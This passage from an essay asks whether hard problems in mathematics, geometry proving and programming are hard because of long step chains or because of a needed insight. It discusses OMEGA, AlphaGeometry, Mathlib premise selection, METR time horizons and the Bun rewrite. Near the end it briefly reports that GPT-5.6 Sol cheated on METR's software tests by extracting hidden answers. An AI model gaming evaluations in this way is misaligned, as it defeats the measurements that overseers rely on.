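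That conclusion may be too strong, because the model hadn't mastered every skill. Practice raised its accuracy on one kind of pattern-matching problem from 6% to only 22%. By the product prediction, it should fail at least 78% of the combined problems that need this skill, even if combining the skills adds no difficulty. We can learn about combination from a pair of skills only if the model is good at both, as Thomm and colleagues' models were.

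The model failed most clearly on the transformative test. After RL, its accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy was close to zero in most of the seven families. It improved by 10 points in one family, but only by using the old method on simple cases where that happened to work. On matrix rank, RL raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the problems that needed a new strategy.

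### Finding the right substitution

One of the transformative families asks for the roots of polynomials. A practice problem is

$$-36x^3+272x^2-412x-240=0.$$

The standard method is to try fractions whose numerator divides 240 and whose denominator divides 36. One solution is 5, and dividing by $x-5$ leaves a quadratic whose solutions are 3 and −4/9.

The corresponding test problem is

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0.$$

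Here the same method allows only ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. A solver who knows the right substitution can proceed as follows:

1. Let $x=t-\dfrac{2}{t}$.
2. Expanding the powers and collecting terms gives $x^5+10x^3+20x=t^5-\dfrac{32}{t^5}$. All the other terms cancel.
3. The equation is now $t^5-\dfrac{32}{t^5}=4$. Writing $s$ for $t^5$ and multiplying by $s$ gives $s^2-4s-32=0$.
4. So $s$ is 8 or −4, and both values lead to the same real solution, $x=\sqrt[5]{8}-\sqrt[5]{4}\approx 0.196$.

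(The hint printed in *OMEGA* calls the new equation a quadratic in $t^2$, but it is a quadratic in $t^5$.)

The first line of the solution is the hard part because it uses $t$, which doesn't appear in the question. Every later line is school algebra, and anyone can check the solution by the usual rules. The solution is only a few lines long, so the length of the chain doesn't make the problem hard.

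The substitution needn't seem like magic, though. If $x=t-a/t$, then

$$x^5+5ax^3+5a^2x=t^5-\frac{a^5}{t^5}.$$

The coefficients 10 and 20 fit this pattern with $a=2$. Cubics have a similar identity, $x^3+3ax=t^3-a^3/t^3$, and the corresponding substitution is a standard way to solve them. Someone who has used it on cubics might well try it on the quintic. Whether a problem is "transformative" therefore depends on what the solver has practised. With different practice problems, the same quintic could have belonged in *OMEGA*'s exploratory test, just as the mutilated chessboard was easier for chess experts.

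The way RL works also makes the near-zero scores less surprising. It can reinforce a move only if the model sometimes makes it and earns more reward by making it. Kong and colleagues prove a version of this. In their analysis, if a model makes a certain move in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, the effect of RL on that move is proportional to

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the success rates of attempts with and without the move. If the model never tries the substitution, $q$ is zero. Even if it occasionally did, *OMEGA*'s practice problems would give it no reason to continue, because the standard method already works on them. The training encouraged the old strategy and offered nothing for finding another.

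*OMEGA* shows that practice rewarding one strategy doesn't produce a different one, but models might still be able to learn to change strategy. A fairer test would train a model on many families of problems where the obvious method fails, then test it on a new family where the obvious method also fails. If training improved the model's performance on the new family, the model would have learned something general about when to look for another approach.

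The models' small size is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, but it also has only seven billion parameters. In a related result from He and colleagues, training a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on whole tasks improved it only modestly on problems that needed skills absent from the training, such as storing points in several dimensions. Xu and colleagues trained much larger models, but their controlled tests covered longer chains, not changes of strategy.

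### Three meanings of combining

These studies use the same words, such as "composition" and "skill", for tasks that leave different amounts of work to the solver. With string functions, the expression $g(f(x))$ shows which function to apply first. The solver has to apply the functions and keep track of the intermediate results, much as in multiplication.

Linked word problems leave the solver a little more to do. The solver has to work out how to find Weng's wages, but the text says that the next problem uses them, so someone else has already divided the large problem into smaller ones. The gains from *H1* and *Composition-RL* show that a model can get better at following a plan that the problem provides, so they don't conflict with *OMEGA*'s results.

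*OMEGA*'s combined problems don't come with such a plan. Its designers deliberately chose problems that a solver can't solve by applying one skill and then the other. To find the highest common factor of

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 \quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4,$$

you can factorise them as $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, which gives $x^2+1$. Having practised on integers helps only if you see that polynomials have factors in a similar sense. Finding roots helps only if you see that factors matter here and the roots themselves don't, since $x^2+1$ has no real roots. Neither practice exercise teaches this connection.

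Countdown falls in between. The model has to find the arrangement of operations itself, but there are only four operations and a few numbers, so it can try many arrangements and check each one. In most of mathematics, there are far more possible next steps. In geometry, for example, a proof may depend on drawing a line that is not part of the original problem.

Even recognising that a task is a combination can be difficult for a model. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples in the prompt instead of training them. One task was to replace two words with their opposites and swap them, so that "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompts contained a few examples of the whole task and a varying number of examples of its parts. Adding examples of the parts usually made the models worse at the whole task, because they tended to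 perform only one part, even though they could do either. The study used word tasks and mostly older models.

*OMEGA*'s low scores could arise because the model can't find the right strategy, or because it also can't carry it out. A simple test would be to give the model the substitution $x=t-2/t$ and see whether it then solves the quintic, much as Benzmüller and colleagues gave a theorem prover two definitions and found that it could finish the proof. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that finding the substitution was the main obstacle, while accuracy near zero would mean that the model also can't do the algebra.

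## Choosing lemmas and constructions in proof libraries and theorem provers

In many programs that prove geometry theorems, one part proposes new points and a separate part deduces what follows from them. Researchers can therefore replace the part that proposes points and count how many more problems the program solves. This makes geometry a good place to test whether an insight step is anything more than a search through many small possibilities.

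### Adding a point to a triangle

Suppose two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, are equal, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A deduction engine starts with the given facts and applies fixed rules, such as that two triangles with equal corresponding sides have equal corresponding angles. It adds each conclusion to its list of facts and continues until no rule produces anything new. The finished list is the deductive closure of the given facts.

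If the engine's rules compare only two different triangles, the closure won't include the equal angles, because the figure contains just one triangle. A new point solves the problem:

1. Let D be the midpoint of BC.
2. Then AB = AC (given), BD = DC (because D is the midpoint), and AD is a side of both ABD and ACD.
3. These two triangles have equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.
4. D lies on BC, so these are also the angles of the original triangle.

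D is an auxiliary point, one that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't mention. Once D is in the figure, the rest of the proof is routine. But Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem without a new point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. So whether a theorem needs an auxiliary point depends on the engine's rules, just as the length of a proof depends on the proof system.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a midpoint example to introduce AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program. Its engine deduces everything it can from the premises, using geometric rules and algebra for angles, lengths and ratios. If the results don't include the goal, a language model adds an auxiliary point and the engine deduces more. These steps repeat until the program finds a proof or reaches a limit.

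Few human proofs in geometry exist in a form that a program can read, so the team made its own training examples:

1. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and computed what followed from each.
2. For each conclusion, they traced back which starting facts its proof used.
3. Some proofs used points that weren't necessary for stating the conclusion. The team moved these points out of the problem and into the solution.

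The result was 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which had auxiliary constructions for the model to learn from. Only about 0.05% of the training proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem, so the system learned almost entirely from shorter proofs. This is weaker evidence of easy-to-hard generalization than it seems, because the engine carried out the long deductions for the language model, and because 0.05% of 100 million is still 50,000 long proofs.

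### Thirty olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They compared it with the engine alone and with the engine plus fixed, human-written rules. When OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, for example, one rule extends AO beyond O by its own length.

Two later teams tested their own engines on the same problems. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) added points without a language model in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on only 100,000 problems in *Euclid-Omni*. The table shows how many of the 30 problems each combination solved.

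| Source of new points | AlphaGeometry's engine | Duan and colleagues' engine | *Euclid-Omni*'s engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (deduction alone) | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| General-purpose language model | 15 | – | 17 |
| Fixed rules | 18 | – | – |
| Language model trained on constructions | 25 | – | 22 |
| Random choice | – | 25 | – |
| Numerical rules of thumb | – | 28 | – |

The first row is good evidence for step-chaining. About half of these olympiad problems need no new point, so a program can solve them just by applying known rules until it reaches the answer. People may find these problems hard mostly because they have to choose which of the many possible deductions to make.

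GPT-4, a general-purpose model, solved none of the problems when it had to write the whole proof. Its suggestions helped AlphaGeometry's engine solve only one more problem than it solved alone, while the model trained on constructions helped it solve 11 more. In 2024 this seemed to show that what was missing was a learned sense of which point to add.

Duan and colleagues cast doubt on that with a program that chooses points at random. It adds points in up to six rounds, runs the engine, and starts again with different points if it finds no proof. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry had reported. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they credit it with 24. A proof can therefore be wrong even after a program has checked every step, if the checker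 is faulty.

The rules of thumb make the guesses less random. The program calculates coordinates for an accurate drawing and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that also lies on a circle. For example, the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a point called the orthocentre. If you reflect the orthocentre through the midpoint of a side, it lands on the circle through the triangle's corners. A point with two such properties can link facts about lines to facts about circles, so the program chooses it over an arbitrary one.

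### Whether insight has become cheap search

These results don't establish that guessing is as good as AlphaGeometry's trained model. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, which allows many more guesses in the same time, and its different rules let it recognise that two differently defined points are the same. Some of the gap between 18 and 28 may therefore come from the engine rather than from better ideas. A fair comparison would use the same engine and time limit for every way of adding points.

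Still, the result shows that many of these problems don't need a rare idea. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of including the right construction, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 4,096 attempts succeeds is about 98%. One success is enough here, whereas the $p^n$ model requires every step to succeed. The advantage disappears when a proof needs several unlikely points at once. If it needs three, each with an independent chance of one in a thousand, the chance that any of the 4,096 attempts finds all three is about four in a million. AlphaGeometry's solution to one of the 2015 problems uses three auxiliary points.

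Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7. These problems average 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the 30 original problems. In the table, the random choices and the rules of thumb had up to 8,192 attempts. AlphaGeometry had a smaller search budget than in its original test.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random choice | Rules of thumb |
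|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 80% | 93% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 62% | 83% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 25% | 51% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 7% | 16% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Raising the number of random attempts from 2,048 to 8,192 increased the number of problems solved only from 204 to 218, and none of the additional problems came from the hardest group. So random search has replaced insight on most of the easier problems but very few of the hardest. Looking for coincidences helped at every level of difficulty. A teacher could explain to a student how to do this, which suggests that part of what people call geometric insight is a habit they can learn from ordinary examples.

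Auxiliary points are also unnecessary in some kinds of proof. Wu's method gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations. In principle it can settle all 30 problems without a new point, but the polynomials can become enormous. Trinh and colleagues found that it solved 10 within 48 hours, and Duan and colleagues report that another team later used it to solve 15. A well-chosen auxiliary point is still useful because it allows a short proof that people can read.

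Constructions were still difficult in a recent test for models that read a problem and its diagram and answer without a separate engine. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) includes 635 plane-geometry problems that require additions to the diagram. GPT-5 answered 32% of them completely correctly, compared with 43% on the full test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40%, compared with 48%. The full test also covers other kinds of geometry, so the need for a construction may not explain the whole gap, and newer models may do better. RL on 70,000 examples that needed constructions raised the score of a model with eight billion parameters on these problems from 18% to 32%.

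Random search works in geometry partly because a useless point only slows the engine down, and partly because the engine can check whether it has found a proof. Adding considerations to a moral case at random would have neither advantage.

Choosing constructions is also harder for a program in most of mathematics than in olympiad geometry. A geometry program chooses from a short list of constructions, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections, but nothing on that list would lead it to colour the squares of a chessboard. Even within geometry, the 30 problems leave out inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which AlphaGeometry's language can't express.

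### Finding a lemma in a library

Outside geometry, the new ingredient in a proof is often a lemma that somebody has already proved. Lean, the proof-checking language, has a shared library of mathematics called Mathlib. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 declarations in it, mainly theorems and definitions, and 8.4 million dependencies between them. That is about 27 per declaration, but Lean adds nearly three-quarters of them automatically, so people write only about seven themselves. Someone proving a new theorem therefore has to pick a handful of declarations from more than 300,000.

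This task is called premise selection. A common method converts the goal $g$ and each lemma $\ell$ into lists of numbers, $e(g)$ and $e(\ell)$, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{score}(g,\ell)=\frac{e(g)\cdot e(\ell)}{\lVert e(g)\rVert\,\lVert e(\ell)\rVert}.$$

The prover then tries the highest-scoring lemmas. Training adjusts the numbers so that lemmas score highly for the goals whose proofs used them.

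Similar wording doesn't reliably show which lemmas will help prove a theorem. Euclid's lemma, which is about primes and products, helps prove that √2 is not a fraction, a theorem stated without either term. A program that compared only the words might choose lemmas about square roots instead. But if the library contains proofs that use Euclid's lemma to show that √3 and √5 are not fractions, a program can learn from them that the lemma is useful for similar goals.

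Trained provers have difficulty choosing a lemma that no training proof has used. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with LeanDojo, a set of tools and problems based on Mathlib. In one version of the test, they divided theorems between training and testing at random. In the other, every test proof needed at least one lemma that no training proof had used. Their prover solved about half the theorems in the first version but only about a quarter in the second. A fixed proof tool that doesn't learn from examples also did much worse in the second version, so the theorems there were probably harder in other ways too, and the unfamiliar lemmas explain only part of the drop.

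Later work has used the library's structure as well as its text. Li and colleagues report that a selector built by Petrovčič and colleagues in 2025 did 25% better than text-only methods by using the network of dependencies. For example, if two lemmas often support the same theorems, a program can suggest one when the other is relevant. The network is less helpful for a new lemma, because it contains no earlier uses of the lemma, only the concepts in its statement and the results in its proof.

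People also narrow the choice before they begin. Each Mathlib file lists the other files it needs, and Lean makes everything in those files available. Half of the files use no more than 1.6% of what they import, so even after someone has chosen the relevant parts of mathematics, nearly all the available lemmas are irrelevant to the task.

Premise selection can only find lemmas that are already in the library. To prove that $f(5,5)$ has the property $D$ in Boolos's example, a solver needs the sets $P_x$, which nobody would have put in a library beforehand. Inventing a lemma is also harder to score than selecting one, because a program can't compare a goal with a lemma that nobody has written.

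### Modules in finished proofs

Mathematicians use lemmas to divide their work into manageable parts. In *Modularity in Mathematics*, the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad argues that mathematical knowledge consists of parts with limited interactions, which helps people acquire and use it. For example, you can apply Euclid's lemma if you know what it states, even if you have forgotten its proof.

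*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) examines how this structure affects confidence. In the $p^n$ model, a long enough chain almost certainly contains a mistake, yet mathematicians confidently accept very long proofs. Viteri and DeDeo suggest this is partly because a proof is a network, in which several lines of argument can support the same claim.

Suppose each step is wrong 1% of the time. A chain of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time. If two independent chains of 10 steps each support the same claim, both fail only about 0.9% of the time. A claim can also gain support from its consequences. If your axioms let you prove that 1 + 1 = 2, you have slightly more reason to trust them.

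Researchers mapped the dependencies in 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and in four texts written for human readers. They then simulated a reader whose belief in each claim depends on the claims that support it and those that follow from it. With an error rate of 1% per step, belief in the final theorem exceeded 99% for most of the proofs, though many had more than 10,000 claims.

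The networks also contained modules, groups of claims with many links to one another and few to the rest. In the simulation, a whole module could switch between belief and disbelief much more easily than the same number of scattered claims. This lets a reader become confident about one part of a proof while still doubting another, and keeps doubt about one module from spreading through the whole. Viteri and DeDeo call the boundaries between modules "firewalls". Their evidence concerns simulated belief, not mistakes that mathematicians actually made. They point out that people could also become confident in a theorem with a real error in this way, if enough of its consequences seemed plausible.

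One of the four human texts was Spinoza's *Ethics*, which sets out a philosophical system in the style of Euclid, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. It scored 11 on Viteri and DeDeo's measure of how well modules confine doubt. Euclid scored 21, Apollonius's work on conic sections scored 12, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem scored 5. Of all 52 networks, Spinoza's had the lowest simulated belief in its conclusion, but that was still about 91%.

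So an argument in philosophy can have much the same modular shape as one in mathematics. But the network records only which earlier propositions Spinoza cited, and a reader may think a proposition doesn't follow from them or reject his definitions. The book is also as much about nature and knowledge as about how to live. It would be more informative to compare a range of moral arguments, including some that weren't modeled on geometry.

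### How Mathlib is put together

Mathlib shows how much a library of reusable results can shorten proofs. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured each entry's written length and expanded length. The written length is the number of words and symbols in the Lean source. The expanded length is the number of basic symbols the entry would contain if you replaced every definition and earlier result with its full contents, and kept doing so until only basic symbols remained.

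An entry's depth is the length of the longest path from it down to the basic symbols. Typical entries are roughly 50 to 120 symbols long as written at almost every depth up to about 300, but their expanded length about doubles with each additional layer. One theorem takes nine symbols to write and about 2 × 10<sup>54</sup> when expanded, and the longest entry expands to about 10<sup>104</sup>.

In one sense, advanced mathematics consists of short steps, since an entry near the top of the library is about as long as one near the bottom. This is partly because people split long arguments into lemmas before adding them to Mathlib, and partly because a single word can call a program that fills in many small deductions. The steps would also be longer if earlier contributors hadn't chosen definitions that later ones could use. Aksenov and colleagues think human mathematics stands out from the mass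 of other valid deductions because it compresses so well in this way. They consider it a deep open problem to identify the basic set of concepts that makes this compression possible.

Many dependencies in Mathlib cross between its parts. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to sort declarations into groups that depend heavily on one another. The grouping had a modularity of 0.48, which indicates clear groups with many links between them. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. The groups matched the library's naming system only loosely. About half of all dependencies connect declarations from different parts of that system, so a search for lemmas only under the theorem's own heading would miss many of them.

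A theorem's statement also doesn't fully show which lemmas its proof will need. In Mathlib, 43.9% of dependencies occur in proofs but not in the statements they prove. Some of these are ideas that a reader of the theorem wouldn't expect, but many are technical. For example, the fact that everything equals itself is the second most cited declaration in the library, with 69,580 citations.

New projects rely heavily on this shared stock. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries, including ones on sphere packing and the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib supplies 90.5% of the declarations, and most dependencies in the smaller libraries point to it.

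### What a dependency graph leaves out

These networks record only what the finished proof uses. They leave out the failed attempts, the analogies and the examples that led someone to a definition, so we can't infer from them that mathematicians find proofs one module at a time. For example, if Duan and colleagues' program finds a proof on its 4,000th attempt, the proof contains no record of the earlier attempts.

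Even the measurements depend on how researchers draw the network. Li and colleagues found that the longest chain of dependencies between Mathlib's declarations had 84 layers, whereas Aksenov and colleagues found about 300 with a different method. Park's *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) proposes rules for making such measurements comparable, but cautions that neither the longest chain nor the total number of dependencies determines how hard an argument is to understand or discover.

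AlphaGeometry's training examples are an extreme case. Each auxiliary point in their proofs was already in a random figure before the program had found a theorem to prove, so nobody looked for it. A reader could still easily take these points for the inspired choices of a good geometer.

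## Programming: whether failure grows with task length alone

Programming is also often called compositional, and it offers a more direct test of step-chaining because METR, a research nonprofit, has timed skilled programmers on a large set of software tasks. METR gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are language models with tools for running code and editing files. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. If long tasks are hard only because they are long, an agent's chance of success should depend only on this length.

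METR doesn't count work as a long task if it is long only because it contains many separate problems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems aren't a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

### An agent's half-life

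The simplest theory is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) showed that this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. The agent then has a half-life $h$, like a radioactive isotope, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

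$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

This is step-chaining applied to code, since it is the $p^n$ model with minutes as the steps.

The half-life is the same thing as the 50% horizon, and it determines every other horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set $S(t)$ to 0.8:

$$2^{-t/h}=0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=h\log_2\frac{1}{0.8}\approx 0.32\,h.$$

METR's measurements give lower ratios. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks and Opus 4.6 on a larger set that it introduced in January 2026.

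| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

Ord thought 0.25 was close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data were. But a ratio of 0.09 is hard to reconcile with his model, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is not the only exception. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

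Gus Hamilton then fitted a curve that lets the risk per minute change as a task goes on. Its extra parameter, $k$, is 1 if the risk is constant and less than 1 if it falls. He estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of constant risk. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, since a $k$ of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15.

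Human programmers fit the half-life model even less well. Ord read from METR's chart that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. With a half-life of an hour and a half, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Their success rate may fall more slowly because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, but the chart also combines people of different ability, which would slow the decline too.

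### Tasks that differ in more than length

A low ratio is evidence that the risk isn't the same for all tasks. It doesn't show that the risk falls as an agent works through a task, because METR's curve compares different tasks, not early and late stages of the same task.

Suppose that every task follows the half-life model exactly, but there are two kinds. For 55% of tasks, at every length, the agent's half-life is 35 hours. For the other 45%, it is 33 minutes. The overall success rate then matches both of Opus 4.5's horizons:

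| Length of task | One half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes | Two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 34% |

The agent fails most tasks of the harder kind even when they are fairly short, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any horizon curve of METR's type with a ratio of a quarter or less can come from tasks that each have a constant risk.

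Repeated attempts at the same task show that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, six independent attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across all the models, 83% of such sets of attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if length alone determined the chance of success. They also found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range.

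Repeated attempts can also help separate differences between tasks from changes in risk within a task. If the risk per minute is constant for each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. In Zhao's analysis of METR's original data, a typical leading model was about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task only 1.3 times as long. This suggests that risk rises with length for a given kind of task, the opposite of what the overall curve seems to show.

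That result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. In the larger set of tasks, it disappears if Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. Zhao also left much of the mathematics to AI assistants and then checked it. Zhao offers two explanations for a rising risk. Errors may compound, or the difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to choose between them.

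None of this shows that agents fail for lack of insight. An agent that never thinks of the necessary idea will fail a task every time, but so will one that lacks a tool or misreads the same instruction on every attempt. A faulty scoring program can also mark every attempt as a failure.

### How precise the horizons are

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's method. Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for long ones. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

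The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. This ratio is still about half of what the half-life model predicts.

These problems get worse as agents approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. A METR researcher's account of the method's limitations (METR, 2026) gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval is 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't measure reliably above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's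 *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of doing the task. METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

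### Two ways to divide a program

METR's tasks can't be split into independent pieces, but programmers still have to divide large programs into parts, called modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways to divide a program that makes an index. The program rotates each line of text so that every word comes first once, then sorts the results. For example, "Easy steps add up" appears under "add", "easy", "steps" and "up".

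The obvious design divides the program by step, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing the lines. All of them work directly on the same stored text. In Parnas's preferred design, each module hides a decision from the others. Only one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word.

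Both designs can produce the same index, but they differ in how much has to change when a programmer revises a decision:

| Change | Modules by order of work | Modules that hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines arrive in a new format | one | one |
| The program stores lines differently | all | one |
| The program stores whole rotated lines, not just where each one starts | three | one |

Step-chaining would suggest dividing a program by the order of its steps, but Parnas thought this was almost always the wrong way to begin. His own design lets a programmer write or check one module without knowing how the others work inside. Before there are any modules to work on, though, someone has to guess which decisions are likely to change. That guess resembles a mathematician's choice of definitions, which can also make every later step easier.

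Fred Brooks thought such choices were the main difficulty in software. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he distinguished working out what a program should be, including how its parts fit together, from expressing it in code. If expressing it takes half the effort, a machine that does this instantly can only halve the total. Brooks also argued that a larger program has more *different* parts, not just more copies of the same ones, and that these parts interact.

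In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program relates to the world and why each part is as it is. In his view, they can't fully write this understanding down. He gave the example of a team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates code for a computer. The new team had all its code and documentation but kept proposing additions that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw at once how to do the same things simply within the existing design.

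METR's tasks mostly don't test whether an agent understands an existing program's design. They are self-contained so that a newcomer can do them, and METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon on these tasks and still be poor at extending a program whose design it doesn't understand.

### Translating Bun

A very large programming job can go well when somebody has already made these choices. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the language Zig into another, Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages:

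1. Sumner set up four working copies of the code, with 16 Claude agents on each.
2. In about two days, the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig. Two reviews, whose job was to find faults, checked each change.
3. None of the result compiled at first. Claude fixed the errors one crate at a time (a crate is a unit that Rust compiles separately), which took about 12 hours.

The devtake article *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that the new version passed 99.8% of Bun's tests by May, although it gives higher figures for the size and duration of the work. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, since he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic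 owns Bun and employs him.

If failure depended on length alone, this job would have been nearly impossible. Even at one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 lines, the chance of translating every line correctly is about 0.5%. Checking and repair made the job feasible, and both were possible because Bun already existed. Its files provided a way to divide the work, and the Zig code specified what each part should do. The compiler and the tests then exposed many of the mistakes. Sumner also knew the program better than anyone, so the port doesn't refute Naur's doubts about what people could do without the original programmers.

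### Deciding what to build

Agents do less well when they have to supply the design or the goal themselves. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 failed attempts by two models and noticed that agents still had trouble in "messier" settings, where they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Code can also pass every test and still be hard for others to maintain, and METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

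In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. This is mainly a problem of specification, because the designer has to decide what to measure and what should count as success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though the models kept improving rapidly on some other tasks.

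This result fits Brooks's view, but it doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of length. Designing a useful test may take a researcher a long time, and people may apply a stricter standard than the one used in automatic scoring. A better experiment would pair tasks that take people equally long, one with a finished design and the other with only a goal. If length alone matters, agents should do equally well on both.

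## Research mathematics done by AI in 2026

An open problem in mathematics has a precise goal but comes with no plan for reaching it. In 2026 language models began to solve such problems, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Their solutions are new evidence about what made the problems hard. The models may have carried out long chains of routine steps more reliably than people can, combined known techniques that nobody had thought of combining, or produced new ideas.

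### The unit distance problem

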